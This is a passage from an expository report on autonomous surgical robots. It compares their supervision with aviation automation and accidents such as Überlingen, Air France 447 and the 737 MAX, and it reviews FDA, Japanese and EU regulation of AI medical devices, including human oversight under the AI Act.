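In September 2026, Kilmer and colleagues, also from Krieger's laboratory, chose a different design for their kidney robot. They argue that SRT-H's approach of making mistakes and correcting them is unsuitable for removing tumours, because a cut into the tumour usually goes unnoticed and may spread cancer cells before the robot can correct it.

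Their robot works in a cycle:

1. A depth camera records the visible surface of the kidney.
2. A neural network estimates where the hidden tumour lies, along with the 6 mm of surrounding tissue that the robot should remove with it.
3. Conventional software with fixed rules plans the next cut.
4. A person approves the plan or asks for a new one.
5. One arm cuts while another lifts the tumour with a suction gripper.

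The researchers trained the network separately for each kidney, using a model built from the patient's CT scan. A simulation cut and deformed this model in thousands of ways, so the network learned to match what was visible on camera to what lay underneath.

The robot made 77 cuts to remove eight tumours from gel kidneys and never cut into a tumour. The margin it removed around each tumour differed from the planned thickness by 1.61 mm on average. As with SRT-H, eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31%. Surgeons leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in about 5.5% of these operations, so the robot would need 53 consecutive successes to show that it does better. The gel did not bleed, and the set-up imitated open surgery, which gives more room to work than keyhole surgery.

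The objection to self-correction also applies in part to the gallbladder. If the clip applier approaches both tubes, the error is visible and the robot can still move the applier away. Once the scissors cut the wrong duct, no corrective instruction can undo the damage. A version of SRT-H could therefore correct its own grasping and positioning but wait for a surgeon's approval before each of the two cuts. This would probably add only seconds to a five-minute phase and would leave the irreversible choices to a person, as the human-decides rule requires.

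### Learned movements in live animals

People remotely controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026, so those operations provide no evidence about autonomy. Other teams have tested learned policies in live animals, at first on small supporting tasks. A 2025 study by Long's team used policies trained in simulation to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a robot grasped and stretched a live pig's bowel beside an instrument that a person controlled.

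In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues went further by using a learned policy to remove the appendix from live rabbits (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). They collected their demonstrations without a robot, by attaching sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments. Most keyhole surgery is still done by hand and recorded only on video. *SurgVIL* (2026) describes an attempt to train robots from such video, but Yee and colleagues put the position error of this approach at 6 to 12 mm, compared with about 1.4 mm in depth for their sensors.

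The team trained the policy on 849 recordings from four rabbits, then tested it on four others. The surgeon put the instruments in place, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. In three rabbits, two robot arms took 15 to 34 seconds to grasp and lift the appendix and cut it off with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, the control software stopped an arm near the limit of its movement before the policy began, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

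These animals were breathing and had flowing blood, so the test was more realistic than SRT-H's in those respects, but it was also smaller. One of the four attempts failed, so the true failure rate could be as high as 75%, though the failure came from the arm's control software, not the learned policy.

The surgeon also decided when to start each of the operation's four phases (approach the appendix, lift it, approach with the cutting instrument, cut), and did so by pressing a key. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, much as SRT-H's high-level policy chooses the next task. With the camera used in the live operations, the software's output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In an earlier simulation, using such software's predictions instead of the correct phase had cut the rate of successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

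Yee and colleagues also tested whether training on dead tissue first helps. They trained one version of the policy only on the live recordings and another on 533 recordings from rabbit cadavers before the live ones. The cadaver training reduced the policy's errors in predicting the surgeon's movements when they used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when they used all of them. This suggests that SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations on dead tissue could provide a useful start, but that the team would still need to record many operations on living animals.

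## Automation in flight and what it shows about surgery

One argument for autonomous surgery is that patients should accept it because passengers already accept air travel, which is very safe even though automation controls an airliner for most of a flight. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article for surgeons, opens with a similar argument about cars, in which an imaginary speaker is happy with self-driving vehicles but calls autonomous surgery impossible. The article also compares surgeons who fear for their jobs to the English weavers who smashed mechanical looms.

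The surgeon Atul Gawande drew a different lesson from aviation in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), arguing that operating teams should use checklists as pilots do. His proposal concerns how people work together and is compatible with any level of automation, including none.

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Passengers have therefore accepted automation with two trained people watching it, so their acceptance is not a precedent for surgery without a surgeon.

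Patients seem to make a similar distinction. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* found the public more open to semi-autonomous systems than to fully autonomous ones, mainly because of concerns about safety and reliability. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, people were more willing to let a robot help remove an appendix than operate on a brain. *Acceptance of patients towards task‐autonomous robotic cochlear implantation* found high acceptance for one specific task, placing a hearing implant in the inner ear. Only about 16% of patients said they would be unlikely to agree if their surgeon recommended it, and no parent ruled it out for a child.

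Acceptance doesn't show that a system is safe, though. The comparison with flight is useful mainly because aviation has spent decades dividing decisions between people and machines, sometimes in ways that caused deaths.

### What aircraft automation decides

An ordinary autopilot makes few choices. The pilots enter a route, height and speed, and the machine holds them. Automatic landing, which airlines have used since the 1960s, is similar. The crew chooses the runway and decides whether to use the system, which follows radio beams to the ground while the pilots watch, ready to climb away. Of the four functions of a decision, the pilots handle selection and the machine handles execution, as with a robot that mills bone to an approved plan.

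Other systems divide the work differently:

| System | Who selects the action | Who carries it out | Nearest surgical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot or automatic landing | Pilots | Machine | A robot milling bone to an approved plan |
| Collision-avoidance system on airliners | Machine | Usually the pilots | An overlay that the surgeon had to obey |
| Ground-collision system on fighter jets | Machine | Machine | A limit that stops a bone saw at soft tissue |
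| Emergency landing system on small aircraft | Machine | Machine | None |

None of these systems needs machine learning. Their designers wrote the rules in advance, so engineers can inspect them, which they can't do with a learned policy such as SRT-H's.

### The first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop without a pilot. It is meant mainly for a small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself.

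Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a flight from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and the system activated itself. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had added Autoland ten months earlier, King Air Magazine reports. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on, according to Heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Autoland landed the aircraft safely, and nobody was hurt.

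The human-veto rule worked in this case. The machine chose and acted, and two conscious pilots let it continue because they judged that safer than taking over in difficult conditions. The incident did not test the kind of emergency in which the system is most needed, because these pilots could have intervened if it had made a mistake. One success in one attempt is also compatible with almost any failure rate.

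A surgical equivalent would have to finish an operation, or at least make the patient safe, if the surgeon collapsed. No surgical robot described so far could do this. Hospitals also need it less, because another surgeon can usually reach the operating table, whereas a replacement pilot cannot board an aircraft in flight.

### A fighter jet that takes control from its pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further, because it overrides the pilot. Fighter pilots can black out in tight turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, in which the aircraft was undamaged before impact.

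The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it. In one recorded case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and his aircraft was heading for the ground. The system began the recovery, and he came round in time to help finish it.

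The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS since late 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's website gives the same total on a page that refers to 2020 as a future date, so the figure may be out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. If that estimate is right and these collisions cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of those deaths (0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735).

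Lockheed Martin and the laboratory developed the system together, so neither is an independent judge of it. Some of the pilots might also have pulled up on their own at the last second, though an unconscious pilot could hardly have done so. Military buyers seem convinced. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

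Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, is the strongest case in aviation against requiring a human to make every decision. The student pilot would have died if the system had needed approval for each manoeuvre. Auto GCAS also only formally satisfies the rule that a human must be able to veto the machine, since an unconscious pilot can't use the veto.

Pilots tolerate such an intrusive system partly because it rarely intervenes. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists activating only when necessary as one of the system's design requirements. A surgical version might lock the scissors when they were about to close on the main bile duct. The surgeon would still choose where to cut, but the machine could block a cut.

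Locking a surgeon's scissors near the bile duct is harder than steering an aircraft away from the ground, for two reasons. First, Auto GCAS has an accurate map of the terrain, whereas surgical software has to find the duct in each new patient. The detector that reported a main bile duct in 25 of 31 video clips without one would often lock the scissors by mistake. Second, pulling up is nearly always safe for an aircraft about to hit the ground. Locking the scissors is usually safe, but not when the surgeon is cutting towards a bleeding artery to close it, so the surgeon would need a quick way to override the lock.

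### Überlingen: a crew followed a person over the machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals and select opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

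Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS. The Russian crew were already descending and continued, and the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet.

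The controller did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received. He was working two stations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system and his main telephone lines. The BFU also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller.

The accident counts against the idea that a person's judgement should always prevail over a machine's. TCAS had newer information than the controller, and it coordinated both aircraft while he was directing only one. But the aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If the cargo crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Russian aircraft would probably have passed about 1,000 feet below them.

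Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS instructions even when a controller contradicts them, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot usually still flies the manoeuvre, although some newer autopilots can do it themselves. Even when flying by hand, the pilot decides in form only, because the pilot has a duty to carry out the manoeuvre the machine has selected.

The rule that pilots must obey TCAS suits surgery only where the reasons for it also apply. Pilots have to obey because they have seconds to act, can't stop in mid-air, and depend on the other crew doing the opposite. A surgeon who disagrees with an overlay is seldom in that position. Sudden bleeding is an exception, but researchers have hardly tested how the software performs then. Hospitals can still learn from the Überlingen collision that the team should agree before the operation on what to do when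 the software and a colleague disagree.

### Air France 447: the machine handed back control

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

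The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never responded. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

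The instruments made the crew's task harder. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose enough to restart the warning. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed.

This accident weakens the case for the human-veto rule, which assumes that a person who has been watching a machine can take over when it fails. Here, two qualified pilots could not. The automation flew the easy part of the flight and disengaged at a difficult moment, when the crew had almost no time to work out what had happened.

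A surgical robot at level 3 could hand back control in the same way. If it stopped because blood had covered its camera, the surgeon would have to deal with the bleeding and work out what the robot had already clipped. After 200 uneventful operations, the surgeon might not have been watching closely enough to know.

The Air France 447 accident can also be read as a case for more automation. The aircraft was flying level when the autopilot disconnected, and a machine could have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was essentially to hold a known pitch angle and engine power until the readings returned. The accident therefore supports two opposite remedies, keeping the crew better practised or building automation that copes with more failures. It gives little support to a middle arrangement in which automation handles most situations and a person seldom takes part.

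### Boeing 737 MAX: a veto that pilots did not know how to use

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on only one of each aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was reading about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS responded to a stall that wasn't happening. The captain repeatedly raised the nose with a switch on the control column, and each time the software waited a few seconds and pushed it down again.

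The pilots could override MCAS with two switches between their seats, which cut power to the motor it used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to diagnose a system they had never heard of while the false reading triggered a confusing set of other warnings. The day before, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

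The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that should have raised the nose. Power returned to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report, from 2022, concentrated on MCAS. US investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but said the report should also have covered how the crew handled the aircraft, including its speed.

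The 737 MAX crashes are a serious objection to a carelessly designed human-veto rule. A stop button protects patients only if the surgeon knows what the machine can do, recognises the fault in time and can put things right afterwards. Stopping a robot after it has cut the wrong duct would not repair the duct, just as cutting the power to MCAS did not restore control when the pilots could no longer turn the trim wheel by hand.

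The 737 MAX crashes don't show that people must make every choice, since Boeing's remedy was mostly better automation. The new MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time it detects a stall, and it can't push harder than the pilots can pull. A surgical robot could follow similar rules. Before an irreversible cut, it could require two independent kinds of evidence about the duct, such as the camera image and a dye that makes bile glow.

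### Pilots' loss of skill

People can take over from a failing machine only if they can still do its job. In November 2026, a US safety group for private and other non-airline flying warned that over-reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

An experiment with airline pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off varying amounts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display,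 deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures.

The study had only sixteen pilots and did not follow the same people over time. But if surgeons are similar, a hospital that used robots should worry less about whether its surgeons could still place a clip neatly than about whether they could still work out which tube to clip. The colonoscopy studies, which had conflicting results, measured a similar skill, because spotting a polyp depends on judging what is on the screen.

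Airlines deal with this through regular simulator sessions and by having pilots fly by hand on real flights when conditions are easy. Surgeons could likewise perform some straightforward operations without the robot, at least while the robot is no safer than they are.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours at a time during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. EASA required the arrangement to be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to examine it.

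Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that there would be situations in which equal safety could not be demonstrated. They based this on published research, a survey, interviews with industry and two sets of simulator experiments. Their main concerns were:

- **Incapacity:** A fellow pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague has become incapacitated, according to a simulation study. Sensors were not yet as reliable, especially when a pilot was only partly impaired.
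- **Cross-checking:** Nobody would catch the lone pilot's mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot had returned.
- **Waking up:** A pilot's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. In the simulator, many pilots found it hard to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period during an emergency.

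They also pointed out that healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours, roughly the length of one solo period.

The evidence has limits. One experiment found no effect of sleepiness on how crews performed after an interrupted solo period, but it had few participants. Manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they were designing, so the researchers could not judge whether the systems would solve the problems. Nobody has shown that one pilot is as safe as two, but that is weaker than showing that one pilot is more dangerous.

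EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. It is now focusing on "smart cockpit" technology that supports two pilots, and says this technology would have to prove its benefit in normal two-pilot flights before anyone considered removing a pilot. EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns reduced crews.

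The pilots' federation IFALPA doubts that any technology could make up for the missing pilot. Its members have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers on the other side have sales at stake, but EASA's researchers share several of IFALPA's concerns.

Regulators remain open to automation in general. In June 2026, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to introduce automated cockpit technology faster, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA is also preparing specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

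In September, however, the FAA stopped granting exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) gives two reasons. These jets had about twice the accident rate of smaller Citations flown by one pilot, and many organisations had broken the conditions of their exemptions, in some cases by falsifying records of pilots' tests. Both groups of jets flew with one pilot, so the difference in accidents may come from the aircraft rather than the lack of a second pilot. The broken conditions are the clearer warning for hospitals, because a rule that a robot may operate only with an alert, trained supervisor protects patients only if someone checks that the supervisor is trained and present.

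EASA's approach would suit surgery well. A company that wanted one surgeon to supervise robots in two operating rooms would first have to show, while a surgeon was still at every table, that its technology detected problems as quickly as the surgeon did.

### Identical aircraft and varied bodies

Aircraft of the same model behave almost identically, so testing one reveals a great deal about the others, and fixing a design flaw protects them all. Patients, however, will always differ in the paths of their ducts and arteries, in scarring and in how easily they bleed.

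Aviation restricts automation to conditions it can handle. Crews use automatic landing only on suitable runways and within wind limits. Hospitals could likewise reserve a robot for patients whose scans and exposed anatomy met strict criteria. This would be easier for bone surgery, because scans show bone clearly, than for gallbladder surgery, where unusual anatomy can go unnoticed until it is too late to prevent an injury.

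### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Designers of large airliners must show that any fault likely to destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure can destroy it. They can't test that rate directly, because ruling out a higher one with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years.

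Engineers combine components instead. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or once in 10 billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the failures really are independent. On Air France 447, the same ice affected several speed probes at once. The calculation also depends on how seriously designers rate a fault. Boeing put an unwanted activation of MCAS in a category well below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds.

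Surgical manufacturers could meet a similar standard for motors, brakes and power supplies, but they have no comparable method for learned anatomy recognition. Two networks trained on the same surgeons' markings may highlight the same wrong duct, so a second network may help very little. Surgery will lack such a method until developers find checks that fail for different reasons, such as a dye used alongside the camera.

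A surgical robot doesn't need to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion target to be worth using. Surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in up to about 3 in 1,000 gallbladder removals, so a robot that caused one in every 10,000 would spare many patients. Comparing the aviation and surgical figures directly would make surgery look even worse than it is, because the aviation figure covers only faults in the machine, while the surgical one includes human error.

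### Simulators

Airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures and other emergencies that most of them will never face in flight. Simulators can reproduce these emergencies convincingly because engineers know how an aircraft responds to its controls. Living tissue tears, bleeds and swells in ways that are harder to model, and it varies from patient to patient.

Much of this gap could close. A simulator could train surgeons to take over from a robot without reproducing all of surgery. It could stop a simulated robot halfway through clipping a duct, cover the camera with blood and hand control to the surgeon. Surgeons could also learn to recognize injuries from recordings, such as those in the test with 150 surgeons, even without realistic simulated tissue. Training robots is harder because a learned policy may pick up errors in the simulation that a surgeon would ignore.

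### Reporting incidents

EU law requires pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers to report many kinds of incident within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Airliners also carry flight recorders, and the number of flights is known, so investigators can calculate incident rates. The public reports on the TruDi sinus navigation system, by contrast, gave neither a reliable count of injuries nor the number of operations.

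Nothing about the human body prevents hospitals from collecting safety data as aviation does. Surgical robots already produce video and can record each movement of their instruments. Governments could require hospitals to keep these records, count operations and report near misses. Patients' privacy and surgeons' fear of lawsuits are obstacles, but aviation has also faced fear of lawsuits, and it gives some legal protection to people who report honest mistakes.

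Even a good reporting system depends on what people write down. The crew who survived the MCAS fault the day before the Lion Air crash did not record that they had used the cut-off switches or that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight, so the next crew took off without knowing either fact.

### The chance to abort

Pilots can abandon a landing and try again, or divert to another airport, but they can't stop in the air the way surgeons can often stop during an operation. Before making the first cut in a duct, a robot could hold still for several minutes while a surgeon examined the anatomy or called a colleague. In this respect, automation should be easier to supervise in surgery than in flight.

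The advantage disappears once an artery is bleeding or the robot has cut the wrong structure. That part of the difference between flight and surgery is permanent, but engineers can limit the harm by making a robot wait for approval before each irreversible step. Hospitals can also keep a surgeon at the table, ready to open the abdomen. A remote supervisor with only a stop button would have no equivalent of a pilot's second attempt at landing.

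### A pilot who shares the risk

A crash that kills the passengers usually kills the pilot too, whereas a surgeon is not physically harmed when a patient dies. This difference will not change, and some patients may consider it a good reason to trust pilots more than surgeons.

Human surgeons don't share the patient's physical risk, so the fact that robots don't either is a weak argument against robots in particular. Sharing the risk also doesn't prevent a mistake that the person doesn't notice. The crew of Air France 447 had every reason to save the aircraft but did not understand that it had stalled. Similarly, being in danger themselves would not have helped surgeons who mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct to identify the right one.

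## What regulators and courts require

In American surgery, the FDA decides which devices companies may sell, while the states license the people who use them. A rule about what a robot may do would therefore come from a different authority than a rule about what a surgeon must do. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration both approves aircraft and licenses the pilots who fly them.

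### The FDA's three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Most devices that need a review before sale take one of three routes, which the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device of low to moderate risk when a similar device, the "predicate", is already legally on sale. The company has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate.
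- **De Novo classification** is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, not by comparison.

To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the company's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. As Norden and Rosecrans (2022) explain, a new device that isn't substantially equivalent is automatically in class III and needs premarket approval. If the device is not very risky, the company can file a De Novo request instead.

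Once the FDA has authorised a device through De Novo, later devices can use it as a predicate, according to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. GI Genius, the first AI polyp detector for colonoscopy, went through De Novo in 2021, and competitors then obtained 510(k) clearance by comparing their software with it.

The FDA does not reserve any of the three routes for autonomous devices. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, says the FDA cleared its teleoperated robots through 510(k). The FDA also cleared the autonomous TSolution One through 510(k).

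### Similarity to an older device

Recognition software is well suited to the 510(k) route. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images, so recognition software is still a medical device. An overlay touches no tissue and the surgeon can ignore it, so the software is easy to present as moderate-risk. Most moderate-risk (class II) devices need a 510(k), according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. The company can often use older software that displays or labels images as the predicate.

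Critics object that being similar to an old device doesn't prove that a new one is safe. The old device may never have been tested in a clinical trial, and small differences can add up over several generations of products. For example, companies obtained 510(k) clearance for vaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse by comparing it with earlier surgical mesh. The FDA moved it to class III in 2016, after many reports of complications, and in 2019 ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they hadn't shown that it was safe and effective enough.

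The FDA replies that a 510(k) review is more than a comparison on paper and can require clinical data. The average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The agency has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 84% of them since 2012. It also points out that each year companies recall fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices for faults in the two more serious categories.

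The recall figure is less reassuring over the lifetime of a device. If 2% of devices had a recall each year, and the years were independent, about 18% would have at least one within ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Recalls also cover only faults that someone has noticed. The barred predicates show that the FDA corrects its mistakes, but it acted on mesh after thousands of patients had complained.

For an overlay, the comparison can also miss the main risk, which is that surgeons trust the system too much. A new system might match its predicate's Dice score but display its results in a way that encourages too much trust. The FDA could address this by asking for a test with surgeons as part of the 510(k), without moving overlays to premarket approval. The 150-surgeon test of EUREKA shows such a study is feasible.

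### Software changes after clearance

If a company retrained an overlay after clearance, surgeons could be using software no regulator had examined. To prevent this without a new review for every update, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, which the company submits with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects.

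If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without another application. FDA staff explained in a webinar that the legal basis, section 515C of the device law, applies to all types of device. A change that isn't in the plan or fails the plan's tests still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

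A plan for a gallbladder surgery overlay might let the company retrain the software on videos from more hospitals. The new version would have to find at least 80% of the danger zone in a fixed set of test operations and colour no more of that zone as safe than the old version did. The plan could not allow the company to turn the overlay into a system that locks the surgeon's scissors, because that would be a different use.

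This answers the objection well if the tests are good. If the test set contained no inflamed gallbladders, an update could make the software worse on them and still pass. A company that used the same test set for every update could also end up fitting the software to those particular operations.

### The practice of medicine

The FDA has much less power over how surgeons use a device once it is on sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. For example, surgeons use robots in cancer operations, although the FDA has not authorised any surgical robot specifically for preventing or treating cancer.

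In 2021 the FDA warned about the use of surgical robots for cancer treatment. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (2021), by lawyers who advise device companies, called the warning an intrusion into surgeons' choices. The lawyers argued that the FDA should only check whether a robot is safe and effective for performing surgery, perhaps with 30 days of follow-up. That would be long enough to reveal most bile leaks but not a tumour that grew back a year later.

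Congress can change how far the FDA's power over medical devices extends. The FDA had banned electric shock devices for stopping self-injury and aggression. FDLI's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food* (2022) recounts how a centre that used them challenged the ban as interference in the practice of medicine. The centre won in 2021 because the ban covered only one use of a device that remained legal for others. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to ban particular uses. The agency could now, in principle, allow a robot to cut bone but ban it from cutting soft tissue, if it found that the soft-tissue use posed an unreasonable and substantial risk of injury.

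The rules also leave a gap for software that doctors make themselves. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for their own practice don't have to register as manufacturers, according to Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*. A surgeon who trained an overlay on her own videos might be able to use it without FDA review, but a hospital group that gave the same overlay to 40 surgeons would have a much weaker claim to the exemption.

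### A machine can't hold a medical licence

States license people to practise medicine, so an opponent of autonomous surgery can argue that a robot that chooses where to cut is practising without a licence. The usual reply is that the supervising surgeon holds the licence and the robot is an instrument. This is convincing for a robot that mills bone to a plan the surgeon approved, but strained for a level 4 robot, because the surgeon would have made few or none of the choices.

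A second reply is that the purposes of licensing matter more than the licence. A licence shows that someone has checked the doctor's competence, and it allows a medical board to stop a dangerous doctor from practising. Regulators can also test a robot and take it off the market, which would stop every copy at once. But the robot's test is much narrower than the surgeon's. The FDA clears a device for listed uses, which might include clipping a duct but not controlling bleeding, while patients expect a licensed surgeon to handle whatever happens during the operation.

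Legislators could also change who or what may hold a licence. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if the state and the FDA both authorised it, but the bill does not cover surgery.

Article 17 of Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act reserves medical practice for doctors. In December 2018, the health ministry issued a notice on how this applies to AI programs that support diagnosis and treatment. Under the notice, the doctor still diagnoses and treats the patient, and is responsible for the final judgement.

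This is close to the human-decides rule and allows overlays such as EUREKAα. But the notice concerns programs that support a doctor, so it doesn't settle how a robot that cut soft tissue without a command would be regulated. Since 2020, Japan has also let companies get advance approval for planned software changes, much as the FDA does.

### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

Two EU laws apply to AI in surgery. The older, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since May 2021. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products.

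The regulation classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An image overlay for gallbladder surgery could plausibly belong in class IIb or class III, since cutting the main bile duct can be fatal.

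Another EU rule puts a treatment device in class III if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines what it does to the patient. The examples are closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators. The rule might well cover a robot like SRT-H, which interprets the camera image and acts on its own interpretation. The EU therefore comes closer than the FDA to treating autonomy itself as a reason for stricter review.

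### What Article 14 demands

The newer law, the AI Act, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check the product. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this includes the vast majority of medical devices that use AI.

Article 14 of the Act concerns human oversight. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

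- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

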